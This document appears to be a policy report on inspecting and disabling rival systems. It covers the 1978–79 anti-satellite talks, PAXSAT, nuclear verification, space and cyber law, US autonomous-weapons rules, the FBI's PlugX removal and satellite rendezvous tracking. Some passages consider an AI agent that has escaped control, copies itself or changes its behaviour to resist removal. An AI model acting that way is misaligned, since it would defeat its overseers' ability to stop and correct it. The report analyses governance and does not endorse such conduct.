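The negotiators made the most progress on a list of forbidden acts. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria* reports that at their meeting on 4 May 1979, both sides accepted that neither should damage or destroy the other's space objects or change their trajectories. The list did not include approaching a satellite to photograph it, so the rule could have restrained attackers while still allowing inspection. By mid-May the delegations had begun work on a joint text.

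They then disagreed about an exception. Oleg Khlestov, the Soviet negotiator, wanted to let a state take any of the forbidden actions against a satellite that was carrying out a "hostile act". His American counterpart, Robert Buchheim, answered that a government with such worries could consult the other side, seek an amendment or withdraw from the agreement. Khlestov replied that withdrawal would take weeks or months, but a state might have only minutes or hours to respond. Buchheim found it hard to take seriously a monster that could appear in seconds and eat Cleveland, and argued that the United States would detect any such threat while the Soviet Union was still building it.

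General Bradburn, another member of the American delegation, made the more damaging point that if each side could decide for itself what was hostile, the agreement would seem to permit exactly what the two sides could do without one. Vance told the Soviet ambassador on 17 May that the exception would make the agreement "hollow", according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. His talking points described this as perhaps the hardest remaining issue.

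Khlestov's argument about time is stronger now than it was in 1979, because a satellite that flies itself could turn an inspection into an attack before diplomats could consult. But Bradburn's objection is stronger too, because the owner of a bodyguard satellite would set the threshold at which its software acts, and so would in effect define "hostile" alone and probably in secret.

The Space Shuttle raised a different problem. It had not yet flown, but it was designed to meet satellites in orbit and bring some of them back to Earth. Soviet negotiators wanted an agreement to end or limit these activities, especially the rendezvous. American officials replied that they did not intend to use the Shuttle as a weapon and that it would be foolish to risk such a valuable craft that way. Leitenberg thinks a disclosure that the Shuttle might inspect Soviet space weapons, though not destroy them,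 weakened this reply. Inspections that might have reassured Washington made the Shuttle look threatening to Moscow.

The dispute over the Space Shuttle continued after the talks ended. In August 1981, four months after the first Shuttle flight, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against weapons in space that expressly covered reusable crewed craft. In a White House memorandum, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the Shuttle's performance might have prompted the proposal. A second Soviet draft, in 1983, would have banned any military use of crewed spacecraft. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that this ban would have obstructed verification of the SALT agreements, because the Shuttle launched the satellites used to verify them.

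Dual use was only one reason the 1978–1979 anti-satellite talks failed. The US State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI*, an official history, says that definitions of anti-satellite capability and the Soviet position on the Shuttle both hampered the talks. The two sides were also unequal. The United States regarded the Soviet interceptor as operational and had not yet tested its own new weapon, so a permanent test ban might have kept it behind. The Pentagon wanted to protect its programme. Yungblud and Zboyev (2019), in *Советско-американские переговоры 1978–1979 годов по запрещению противоспутникового оружия* ("Soviet-American talks of 1978–1979 on banning anti-satellite weapons"), conclude that American diplomats in effect had to win concessions without offering anything of equal value.

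According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union did not want the agreement to protect Chinese or NATO countries' satellites, and it rejected the proposed suspension of tests although it was not testing at the time. Vance's talking points had welcomed an earlier Soviet response to that proposal, so the refusal may have come late.

When the Vienna round ended, both delegations needed instructions from home. They first waited for SALT II to be ratified. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, they never met again, and the Soviet Union resumed interceptor tests in April 1980. *Dual Use Deception* uses these talks as evidence that technology in the dead zone defeats agreement, but the documents fit a more modest reading. Dual use made a hardware ban very hard to define, but the two sides came close enough to agreeing on a ban on certain acts for a joint draft, before that ban lost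 its political support.

### PAXSAT, a satellite to inspect satellites

In the 1980s Canada studied whether countries other than the superpowers could verify a ban on weapons in space. The Canadian company Spar Aerospace and others designed two satellites. PAXSAT B would count tanks and other equipment in Europe, while PAXSAT A would examine other satellites. The study found that radar combined with sensors for visible and infrared light could identify a satellite's type with considerable certainty, and that countries other than the superpowers already had the necessary technology.

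Walter Dorn, a Canadian doctoral student who represented the group Science for Peace at the United Nations, argued in Peace Magazine in 1987 for PAXSAT, an internationally operated satellite that would verify treaties. The superpowers often accused each other of violations, and no third party could check because the evidence came from secret satellites that the accusers controlled. PAXSAT would give other governments evidence of their own. Dorn answered several objections, including that there was no treaty for PAXSAT to verify and that the world needed less advanced technology. He left some questions open, including who should receive the data, and did not discuss whether the verifier might itself be a threat.

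An inspection satellite that had to come close to a suspect satellite could have been used as a weapon, since it could have rammed its target like any other manoeuvring craft. The Soviet proposal to limit the Shuttle's rendezvous would presumably have covered it too. International control would have made an attack less likely by giving many governments a share in the controls. But the satellite would still have been able to ram others, so a state that distrusted some of those governments would have had reason to keep worrying.

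The images also posed a risk, because any picture good enough to reveal a hidden weapon would also reveal how an unarmed spy satellite worked, and PAXSAT's operators would have shared the pictures among many countries. A state might therefore have objected even to an inspector that could not harm its satellites. A narrower design could have reported only whether a satellite appeared to carry a weapon, but other governments would then have had to trust whoever analysed the images. PAXSAT never went beyond study, so nobody learned whether states would have accepted it.

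### What nuclear and chemical inspectors could do

On-the-ground inspection has a much longer record. Wasil and colleagues compare five international arrangements, four of which are relevant to inspection. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines how well nuclear verification has worked. The table combines their findings.

| Agreement | What inspectors may do | Detection record |
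|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, checked by the IAEA | Measure nuclear material and watch declared facilities; under the strongest agreements, look into suspect sites much more readily | Older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities; an opposition group exposed Iran's in 2002 |
| START I | Make routine and short-notice visits; stay permanently at certain facilities and search large vehicles and containers | No known major failure |
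| Chemical Weapons Convention | Make routine visits; arrive within 12 hours of notice for a "challenge inspection", which the state may not refuse | Found that Syria kept using chemical weapons, but could not stop it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing, as the treaty has no inspectors | Missed a Soviet programme with over 50,000 staff; defectors revealed it from 1989 |

None of these inspectors can disable what they inspect. The IAEA reports to its governing board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, and the Council decides on any sanctions or military action. This separation can leave violations largely unpunished. Russia used its Council veto to protect Syria, and the chemical inspectors' findings led to little beyond the loss of some of Syria's rights in their organisation. But the separation also makes it easier for states to admit inspectors, because doing so does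 not give the inspectors the power to shut anything down. An AI monitor that can also halt the system it monitors lacks this advantage.

Governments have sometimes accepted less secrecy than one might expect. Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also let foreign inspectors work close to sensitive equipment. The inspectors usually took simple measurements, such as a missile's size, which limited what they could learn.

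Experts began to study verification measures for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons for the rejection. Inspections might have exposed companies' proprietary information, and a cheat could still have hidden significant work at undeclared sites. These reasons are compatible, since an inspection may reveal too much about honest laboratories and too little about dishonest ones. In that case, the range of openness that Coe and Vaynman say a deal requires may not exist.

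Baker finds that the strongest widely used system for detecting violations in each of three areas (stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, and banning nuclear tests) has caught every known attempt at a serious violation. But there were only a few such attempts, and the count leaves out any violation that nobody discovered.

Weaker systems failed in a consistent way, with inspectors good at checking what a state had declared but poor at finding what it had hidden. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The IAEA has since relied on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspect locations, and opponents or defectors exposed the Iranian and Soviet programmes. A rule on AI systems would face the same difficulty, because counting the declared satellites or data centres would be easier than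 showing that no others existed.

### How far these cases can guide AI policy

States reached agreement on all five arrangements that Wasil and colleagues chose, and on the treaties in Baker's study. These cases can show how inspection works once states have accepted it, but not how often states will accept it. The 1978–79 talks failed, and PAXSAT never reached a negotiation. With so few cases, and several causes behind each outcome, nobody can calculate the chance that a given rule for AI would succeed.

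The START inspections show that rivals will sometimes admit each other's inspectors to their most sensitive military sites, and the 1972 rule shows that they can protect monitors without first banning the weapons that threaten them. These precedents are evidence against the claim that such agreements are impossible, but weaker evidence that states will make them again. In 1972 each government had satellites that the other could attack, and a country far ahead in AI may not feel that it depends on its rivals' restraint in the same way.

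Baker limits his comparison to rules on training AI models with thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could visit and count much as they do nuclear facilities. He argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. He adds that governments were probably less willing to pay for verification in AI because they gave its security risks a lower priority, though this could change. His argument does not extend to an interceptor drone or a program that stops AI agents, which are far easier to move or copy than a data centre.

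Baker's most practical finding is that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI, with gaps that governments could close quickly once they had the political will. That advice assumes governments will have time to learn from early failures. Nuclear inspectors had decades, and it took Iraq nearly building a nuclear weapon to persuade governments to strengthen the rules.

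## Legal texts: what present law says about inspecting and disabling another party's system

Until governments agree on new rules, they have to restrain these systems with older law, almost none of which mentions AI. Most of the relevant rules still apply, because they forbid an act, such as jamming a signal or breaking into a computer, and hold a state, company or person responsible for it. An operator cannot escape them by letting software decide. The larger problem is that the law is much clearer about some acts than others. A company that hacks back at an intruder commits a crime in many countries, but a government that parks a satellite beside a rival's may not be breaking any rule.

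### Approaching and observing

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, comes closest to setting a rule on approaching another state's spacecraft. Article IX requires each state to act in space with "due regard" to the corresponding interests of the others. A state that has reason to believe its plans would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other states' peaceful activities must consult them before going ahead. A state that fears such interference from another state may request consultations.

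Those duties are settled, but it is unclear whether a close approach triggers them, because the treaty defines neither phrase. An unannounced approach forces the other operator to prepare for a collision, which suggests that due regard requires a warning. But a spacecraft that takes photographs from a safe distance arguably interferes with nothing. The state planning the approach is the first to judge whether the duties apply, and the treaty sets no deadline for answering a request to consult. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds no explicit obligation to notify other states of an approach or to keep a distance from their spacecraft.

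Inspecting another state's satellite raises few legal problems if that state consents. In September 2025 a US satellite manoeuvred close to a British military communications satellite, reportedly to inspect it, in an operation the two countries ran together. A state has no right to demand access to another state's satellite in orbit. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens bases and vehicles on the Moon to visitors from other states, on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice, but it does not extend to orbit. Article VIII leaves a satellite under the jurisdiction and control of the state that registered it, so docking with it or moving it without permission would be hard to defend. The treaty does not forbid photographing it. Inspection from the air is more restricted, because each state controls the airspace above its territory and a foreign drone needs permission to enter.

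These duties also cover companies. Under Article VI, a state bears international responsibility for what its companies do in space and must authorise and continually supervise them. If one of Shield Space's planned bodyguard craft harassed a Russian satellite, Britain would be responsible, even if the craft's software had chosen the manoeuvre.

Each state decides how to supervise space activities, and the results are uneven. In the United States, the oceans and atmosphere agency NOAA licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth. It has used those licences to restrict pictures of other spacecraft, though it lifted many restrictions in 2023. Other agencies license launches and radio frequencies, but as of 2025 none had a clear mandate to license a close approach to another spacecraft itself. Japan issued licensing guidelines for satellite-servicing craft in 2021.

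If a satellite collides with another state's satellite while approaching it, the Liability Convention of 1972 makes the approaching satellite's launching state pay for the damage only if the launching state, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. The convention does not define fault. If software was steering the approaching satellite, the best evidence would be the software's logs and code, which are held by the side accused of fault.

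### Jamming

The law on jamming is clearer. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN body that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, forbids members from causing harmful interference to one another's radio services. The term covers any interference that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a service operating within the rules. A member state that deliberately jams another's civilian satellite in peacetime therefore breaks this rule.

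The same constitution, however, leaves governments "entire freedom" over military radio installations, which must follow the rules on interference only so far as possible. The interference rules also cover only radio waves, so they do not apply to a laser that blinds a satellite's camera.

Enforcement is weak because the ITU can publicly condemn satellite interference but cannot punish it, the Moscow Times reports. In June 2024 Ukraine and four other European countries complained to the ITU that Russia was interfering with their satellites, in some cases by inserting violent images of the war into broadcasts. A month later the ITU traced the interference to ground stations in Moscow, Kaliningrad and elsewhere and asked Russia to stop. According to the Moscow Times, Russia denies breaking the rules and accuses NATO countries of doing the same. The ITU could at least locate the source of this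 interference, whereas it is usually impossible to establish the purpose of a satellite's close approach to another.

### Disabling a system in peacetime

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, and the Outer Space Treaty applies the Charter in space. Blowing up another state's satellite or data centre would almost certainly count as force. Governments and scholars disagree about whether interference that leaves the system intact also counts.

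A common test for whether an act counts as force compares its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. The test draws on the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Under it, jamming that brings down an airliner is probably force, but jamming television for an hour is not. Disabling a satellite for a month without damaging it falls somewhere between the two. France's defence ministry said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating a cyber operation with no physical effects as force. Other states look for physical damage or injury, and no international court has decided whether either is required.

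The UN Charter allows self-defence against an "armed attack", which the International Court of Justice in 1986 limited to the gravest forms of force. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. Under either reading, the owner of a bodyguard satellite that fires at another spacecraft merely for coming close could not claim self-defence, because an approach is not yet an attack. The owner would have to show that an attack was imminent, and some states reject even that justification.

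A state can also respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that the law excuses as a response to another state's breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001, and governments broadly accept the main ones. Countermeasures must target the state responsible, aim to make it comply, stay proportionate, avoid force, and be reversible as far as possible. The injured state must normally demand that the breach stop before it takes countermeasures, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights without doing so. For example, a state whose satellite signals are jammed might jam the offender's satellite in return.

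These conditions make the vague rule on approaches a problem for the state whose satellite is approached. If the approach breaks no law, that state has no breach to respond to and may not lawfully jam the visiting satellite on this ground. It can move its satellite, protest, or bring up another of its own. Automation adds the risk of blaming the wrong party. If a state's software misidentifies the culprit and disables an innocent country's system, that state has itself broken the law, even if the mistake was honest.

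This law would be hard to apply to an AI system that had escaped everyone's control. Countermeasures require a breach by a state, and the country where the system was running might have done nothing wrong, unless it knew of the danger and failed to act. A state that disabled the system could instead plead necessity, which excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The Commission framed that plea narrowly, and a state cannot rely on it if the act would seriously harm an essential interest of the other country.

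### Disabling a system in war

Once an armed conflict has begun, the law of war, rather than the Charter's ban, determines which objects a state may attack. Under its well-established basic tests, an attacker must distinguish military objectives from civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, the attacker must take feasible precautions and must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected advantage. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that these rules already apply to autonomous weapons.

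Suppose a data centre runs an army's targeting software along with a hospital's records and a bank's payments. The military use can make the building a lawful target, and the civilian uses do not by themselves protect it. But the attacker still has to weigh the harm to the hospital's patients, and should consider a narrower method, such as disabling only the army's servers. The systems may share so much hardware that no such method exists. If the army could move its software elsewhere within minutes, an attack would bring less military advantage, and the civilian harm would be harder to justify.

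Lawyers disagree about whether the civilian side of that calculation includes lost services. The treaty rule mentions death, injury and damage to civilian objects. On a strict reading, thousands of people losing satellite navigation for a week counts only as inconvenience, unless someone is hurt as a result. A related dispute is whether disabling a computer without breaking it is an "attack" at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says it is, while some states say an attack requires physical damage. If those states are right, much of the law protecting civilians would not apply to the reversible methods that are otherwise the most attractive.

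The law of war also requires inspection. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so a commander who disables a system without trying to find out what it does may break the law even if the target turns out to be military. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that this duty is hard to meet, and a breach hard to prosecute, when a drone flies without a link to its operators, who have chosen a category of target and never see the object it hits. Others reply that the commander who launches such a weapon remains liable for it. That disagreement is one reason some governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

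### American rules for weapons that target machines

US military policy treats equipment as a less sensitive target than people. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is an internal order, not a statute, so it binds only the department, which can rewrite it. It covers weapons that, once active, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and officials of the same rank must approve it again before it enters service.

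The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and that they select only "materiel", meaning equipment and not people.
- Weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on deployment, on the same two conditions.
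- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jammer. This exemption does not depend on an operator supervising them.

The exemption removes only the extra senior-level approval. Exempt weapons must still pass testing, comply with the law of war and let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Some systems are outside the directive, including unarmed craft and anything that operates in cyberspace. The table applies these provisions to hypothetical American systems.

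| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector satellite with cameras and no weapon | No | Unarmed craft fall outside the directive |
| Supervised interceptor drones that protect a staffed base from a drone swarm | No | Local defence against materiel |
| The same drones, sent to find and destroy drones deep in enemy territory | Yes, if they choose their own targets | No longer local defence |
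| Bodyguard satellite that jams visitors by itself | Probably not | Non-lethal force against materiel, if the jammer also meets a separate directive on non-lethal weapons |
| Supervised bodyguard satellite that fires projectiles | Unclear | The text exempts the defence of uncrewed "vehicles and/or vessels" and does not mention satellites |
| Software that shuts down hostile AI agents | No | Cyberspace capabilities fall outside the directive |

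The directive's senior review does not apply to the first and last rows, which cover much of what an AI inspector or AI guard might do. The second and third rows concern identical hardware. The exemptions depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, so they are a behaviour rule that a foreign government cannot check.

The definitions also leave gaps. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that an operator may select a "particular formation of enemy tanks" as a group, but that the formation could scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, they may have crossed from the semi-autonomous category into the autonomous one in mid-flight.

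The directive may be about to change. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and replaced it with the current text in January 2023. The 2023 text added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks of those weapons. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. Outlook India still described the directive as established policy in October, but the Pentagon could have issued a revision without publishing it.

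A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the existing review into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

To speed up approval of counter-drone weapons, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum in September 2026 that calls for legal reviews of them within 10 days and exempts passive sensors and other non-weapon equipment from extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is a rare example of a rule that treats observing a machine more leniently than disabling it.

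Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a November version of the guidance directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". An official who refuses a request must explain the refusal, which makes approval the easier choice. The memorandum speeds up access to counter-drone weapons but does not change the rules for firing them (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). Those rules include a statute that lets the military track, seize or destroy drones threatening certain sites in the United States.

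### Whether machines deserve less protection

One argument for lighter rules is that a weapon that wrongly destroys an uncrewed drone wastes money rather than killing someone. Defence against a swarm may also leave no time for a person to approve each shot, and a slow review could expose soldiers to attacks that the weapon would have stopped. Even the ICRC, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, would allow some others under strict limits.

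Disabling a machine can also harm people, who are often inside it, beside it or dependent on it. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy jet for missiles and killed all three airmen aboard the two aircraft. A weapon of that kind could qualify for the directive's exemption for local defence. The Patriot's designers meant it to intercept equipment, but it could not reliably identify which equipment had people in it.

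In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks, and that it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, specialists and wreckage, and Russia has not confirmed it. The case counts against any general rule that weapons aimed at objects are safe for people. It is less relevant to the American exemptions, which would not cover an unsupervised explosive drone used offensively.

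A harder problem for the exemption for non-lethal force is that people may depend on the target. The exemption is based on the force a weapon applies, not on the consequences. Jamming a navigation satellite applies no force to anyone, but an ambulance or an airliner may be relying on the signal. The case for lighter rules is strong when the target is an isolated drone over a battlefield. It weakens as more people rely on the target, and many people rely on satellites and data centres.

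### Removing software from other people's computers

Private parties may defend their own networks but generally may not attack an intruder's systems in return. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage it without authorisation by sending it commands. The act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not a victim's counter-attack. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which dozens of countries have joined, requires its members to criminalise similar conduct. A company can therefore block a hostile AI agent on its own servers, but it may not break into the machine the agent came from, even if it uses an AI system to do so.

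Police can go further with a court's permission. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let a single judge authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. The FBI's removal of PlugX malware, which ended in January 2025, is an example of such an operation.

PlugX is malware that lets its operators control a computer and steal from it. According to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*, the FBI says that the Chinese government paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop this version. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled the infected machines in September 2023, and that French police had taken over the server by July 2024. Whoever held the server could send PlugX a built-in command to delete the files it had created, stop running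 and erase itself.

In August 2024, the Justice Department obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania to remove the PlugX malware from computers in the United States. The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. Rule 41 gives officers at most 14 days to carry out a warrant, which probably explains why the department needed nine. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks.

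The FBI tested the commands beforehand and found that they did not disturb the computers' legitimate functions or collect the contents of files. It did not warn the owners, because the hackers might have learned of the plan and adapted. Internet providers passed on notices afterwards.

The government's authority to delete malware from other people's computers is well established in practice, but its legal basis has had little testing. Rule 41 mentions searching, seizing and copying information, so the government has to treat deleting a program as a form of seizure. Judges have accepted this more than once, but they hear warrant requests without an opposing side, and an owner who learns later that the FBI removed some malware has little reason to sue. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes another operation, in which officials disrupted a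 network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices in the United States and elsewhere, even though its operators tried to stop them.

### Whether a court could order an AI agent stopped

The PlugX method could probably be used against an AI agent that had broken into other people's computers and was running there. The agent would have got there through the same crime as the malware, and Rule 41 makes no distinction based on whether the intruding program is intelligent. No publicly known warrant has yet authorised this use, so it is an inference from the rule's wording.

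If an agent misbehaves on a cloud server that its operator rents, nobody has hacked that server, so the part of Rule 41 that covers hacked computers would not apply. The simplest remedy is for the cloud company to close the account under its terms of service, which needs no warrant. If the company refuses, the government could seek an ordinary warrant or a court order against the company or the agent's operator. But if the agent also does lawful work for some customers, a judge would have to weigh their interests against the harm it does elsewhere. This issue did not arise with PlugX because nobody had a legitimate use for that malware.

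The safeguards would also be harder to reproduce. The FBI could test its command because PlugX responded to it in a fixed way. An AI agent may have no such command, and one that can write code might copy itself or change its behaviour once the removal began. Eleven months passed between Sekoia's discovery and the first American warrant, and the malware stayed much the same in that time. Judges can approve warrants within hours in an emergency, but the technical preparation would still take time. American warrants also do not authorise the FBI to delete software from computers abroad, so the FBI would need foreign partners as willing as the French police.

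The June 2026 White House memorandum requires US military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no adversary or company, including the one that built the system, can disable or degrade an AI system that their missions depend on. It also requires these systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Letting a foreign inspector only observe a system would not conflict with the ban on outside shutdown, though the government might still refuse for reasons of secrecy.

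## Tracking data: satellites that approach other satellites

Whether a satellite's approach to another satellite is lawful, or justifies a response, depends largely on what its operator intends. Companies, armed forces and amateurs track satellites and can often show in detail how one moved. They have much more trouble finding out what it carries, and they can infer almost nothing about its operator's intent from its movements.

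### How one satellite reaches another

At a height of 550 kilometres, a satellite travels at about 7.6 kilometres per second, and two satellites on crossing paths can pass each other at up to twice that speed. Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 1862 ⟷ ICEYE-X7* forecast a pass for June 2026 between an old Soviet satellite and a commercial radar satellite, at a distance of 6.78 kilometres and a relative speed of 15 kilometres per second. Such passes last about a second and are usually coincidental. In a rendezvous, the relative speed falls almost to zero, which requires deliberate manoeuvring.

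The expensive part is matching the orbital plane, the flat surface on which an orbit lies. To turn its plane by an angle θ at speed v, a satellite must change its velocity by

Δv = 2v sin(θ/2)

At an altitude of 550 kilometres, turning a satellite's orbital plane by 0.8 degrees requires a velocity change of about 106 metres per second. With a common type of hydrazine thruster, that uses fuel equal to about 5% of the satellite's mass. A turn of 10 degrees would use about 45%. An operator who wants to approach a particular satellite therefore launches into nearly the same plane as the target, or waits while the Earth's bulge slowly brings the two planes into line.

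A satellite needs little fuel to catch up with a target in the same orbital plane. Lower orbits are faster, so a satellite behind its target can gain on it by dropping slightly. If its average height is lower than the target's by Δa, it gains 3πΔa on each orbit. At one kilometre lower, it gains about 9.4 kilometres per orbit, or 140 kilometres a day. Dropping that kilometre requires a change in speed of only about half a metre per second, and returning to the target's height to stop gaining requires the same again.

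The visitor must then match the target's orbital period to stay beside it. An error of ten metres in average height makes the two drift apart by about 1.4 kilometres a day, so holding position takes frequent small corrections. A visitor can also circle the target with little thrust by giving its own orbit a slightly different shape.

An approaching satellite's change of orbital plane gives the target warning because it is large, slow and easy to see. After that, the satellite can wait hundreds of kilometres away and then reach the target within a day or two.

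Approaches are easier still in the geostationary belt, about 35,800 kilometres up, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Most of them orbit in nearly the same plane, so an approaching satellite can move from one to the next by changing its speed by less than a metre per second.

### What sensors on the ground can see

Radars measure a satellite's distance and speed, and telescopes record its position against the stars. Analysts fit an orbit to these measurements and look for sudden changes, which indicate that a thruster fired. LeoLabs (2025), an American company with its own radars, reported that its catalogue held nearly 25,000 objects in low orbit, including 99.96% of the satellites in the US military's public catalogue.

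The public catalogue leaves out the orbits of secret American satellites. Amateur observers fill some of the gap, but open data still cover Russian and Chinese inspector satellites more fully than American ones, so a count of approaches by country would understate the American share.

Accuracy is a second limit. Most free tracking websites predict a satellite's position from its published orbital elements, the numbers that describe its orbit. These elements are typically accurate to about a kilometre, and they go out of date as soon as the satellite manoeuvres. When two satellites fly close together, it is also hard to tell which one a measurement belongs to.

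Analysts on the ground can estimate a satellite's size and judge whether it is tumbling, but its payload is mostly hidden from them. Sometimes they can infer its equipment from what it does. After the Russian Earth-observation satellite Resurs-P3 approached the military satellite Kosmos-2562, LeoLabs judged it highly likely that Kosmos-2562 carried an electro-optical payload, which works much like a camera. That inference is reasonable, but the same method would not reveal a weapon that had never been fired.

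In 2018 Yleem Poblete, a US State Department official, described the "very abnormal behaviour" of a Russian satellite. She said Washington did not know for certain what the satellite was and had no way to verify it, the Greek news site iefimerida reported. Russia called her remarks slander based on suspicion.

### Who flies inspectors

Samson and Brett count 13 countries that are developing ways to interfere with satellites: the United States, Russia, China, India, Australia, France, Germany, Iran, Israel, Japan, North Korea, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Their report covers missiles fired from the ground, jamming, lasers and cyberattacks as well as spacecraft, so a country can be on the list without having an inspector satellite. They find that only non-destructive methods are being used in current wars. Tests by four of the countries created 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, 2,773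 of which are still in orbit, which may help explain governments' interest in methods that leave the target intact.

The best-known Russian satellites that approach others in the geostationary belt are two called Luch, or Olymp. The first, launched in 2014, stayed between two Intelsat communications satellites for five months in 2015 and at times came within about 10 kilometres of them. The second suddenly approached another satellite on 12 April 2024, according to *See a Russian inspector satellite get up close and personal* (2024), and the French tracking company Aldoria alerted operators the following month.

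Staying beside a communications satellite for months fits eavesdropping better than attack, but it is still a military concern. In September 2025 Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that both Luch craft were following Intelsat satellites that German forces use, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported. The first Luch has since ended its tour of the belt, and Samson and Brett document its last moves.

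Russia launched Kosmos-2558 into low orbit in August 2022, apparently timing the launch to match the orbital plane of USA 326, a secret American imaging satellite. Observers interpreted its behaviour differently. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell estimated that it had passed USA 326 at least four times at a distance of about 50 kilometres, close enough for detailed pictures, and called it "nosy rather than aggressive". The head of US Space Command called the behaviour irresponsible. International Business Times' *Russian Spacecraft Is Seemingly Chasing Secret US Military Satellite* reports both views and adds that USA 326 later moved to a higher orbit.

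Then in June 2025 Kosmos-2558 released a smaller craft, which went closer. DeAnna Burt, then the US Space Force's chief operations officer, told RFE/RL that the worry was whether the craft was a "kill vehicle" or only there for surveillance, and that it turned out to be for surveillance. This is one of the few cases where an official has publicly ruled out the more alarming explanation. Burt still wasn't reassured, because an attacker would also need to practise finding its target before striking.

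Russia also practises on its own satellites. *'Whatever Russia is testing, it's sophisticated'* reports that in spring 2026 the software company COMSPOC concluded from LeoLabs' radar data that two of them had come within 10 feet (3 metres) of each other, with one making several fine manoeuvres to keep the formation. The formation is credible, but the distance is more doubtful because radar has trouble separating objects so close together.

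The United States' main inspection satellites belong to the Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP). The Air Force made the programme public in 2014 and launched the first two satellites that July. They drift slightly above or below the geostationary belt and manoeuvre to observe other countries' satellites. In 2022, two Chinese satellites moved off in opposite directions as a GSSAP satellite approached, which suggests that China watches for such approaches and does not welcome them. The United States describes GSSAP as surveillance. Russia could describe Luch the same way, and tracking data alone would not show that either description was wrong.

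**China.** In January 2022 the satellite Shijian-21 grabbed a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of the geostationary belt. This removed a hazard, but it also showed that China could drag a working satellite out of position. Burt named the grappling arm as the more alarming of China's technologies. Samson and Brett examine a later experiment, lasting most of the second half of 2025, in which China probably refuelled one satellite from another. Fuel is the main limit on an inspector satellite, so refuelling would let it change orbital plane more often.

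### Kosmos-2612 and ICEYE-X36

ICEYE-X36 is a radar satellite that can take images of the ground at night and through cloud. The American arm of the Finnish company ICEYE operates it. The company has supplied Ukraine with images since 2022 but has not confirmed which of its satellites take them.

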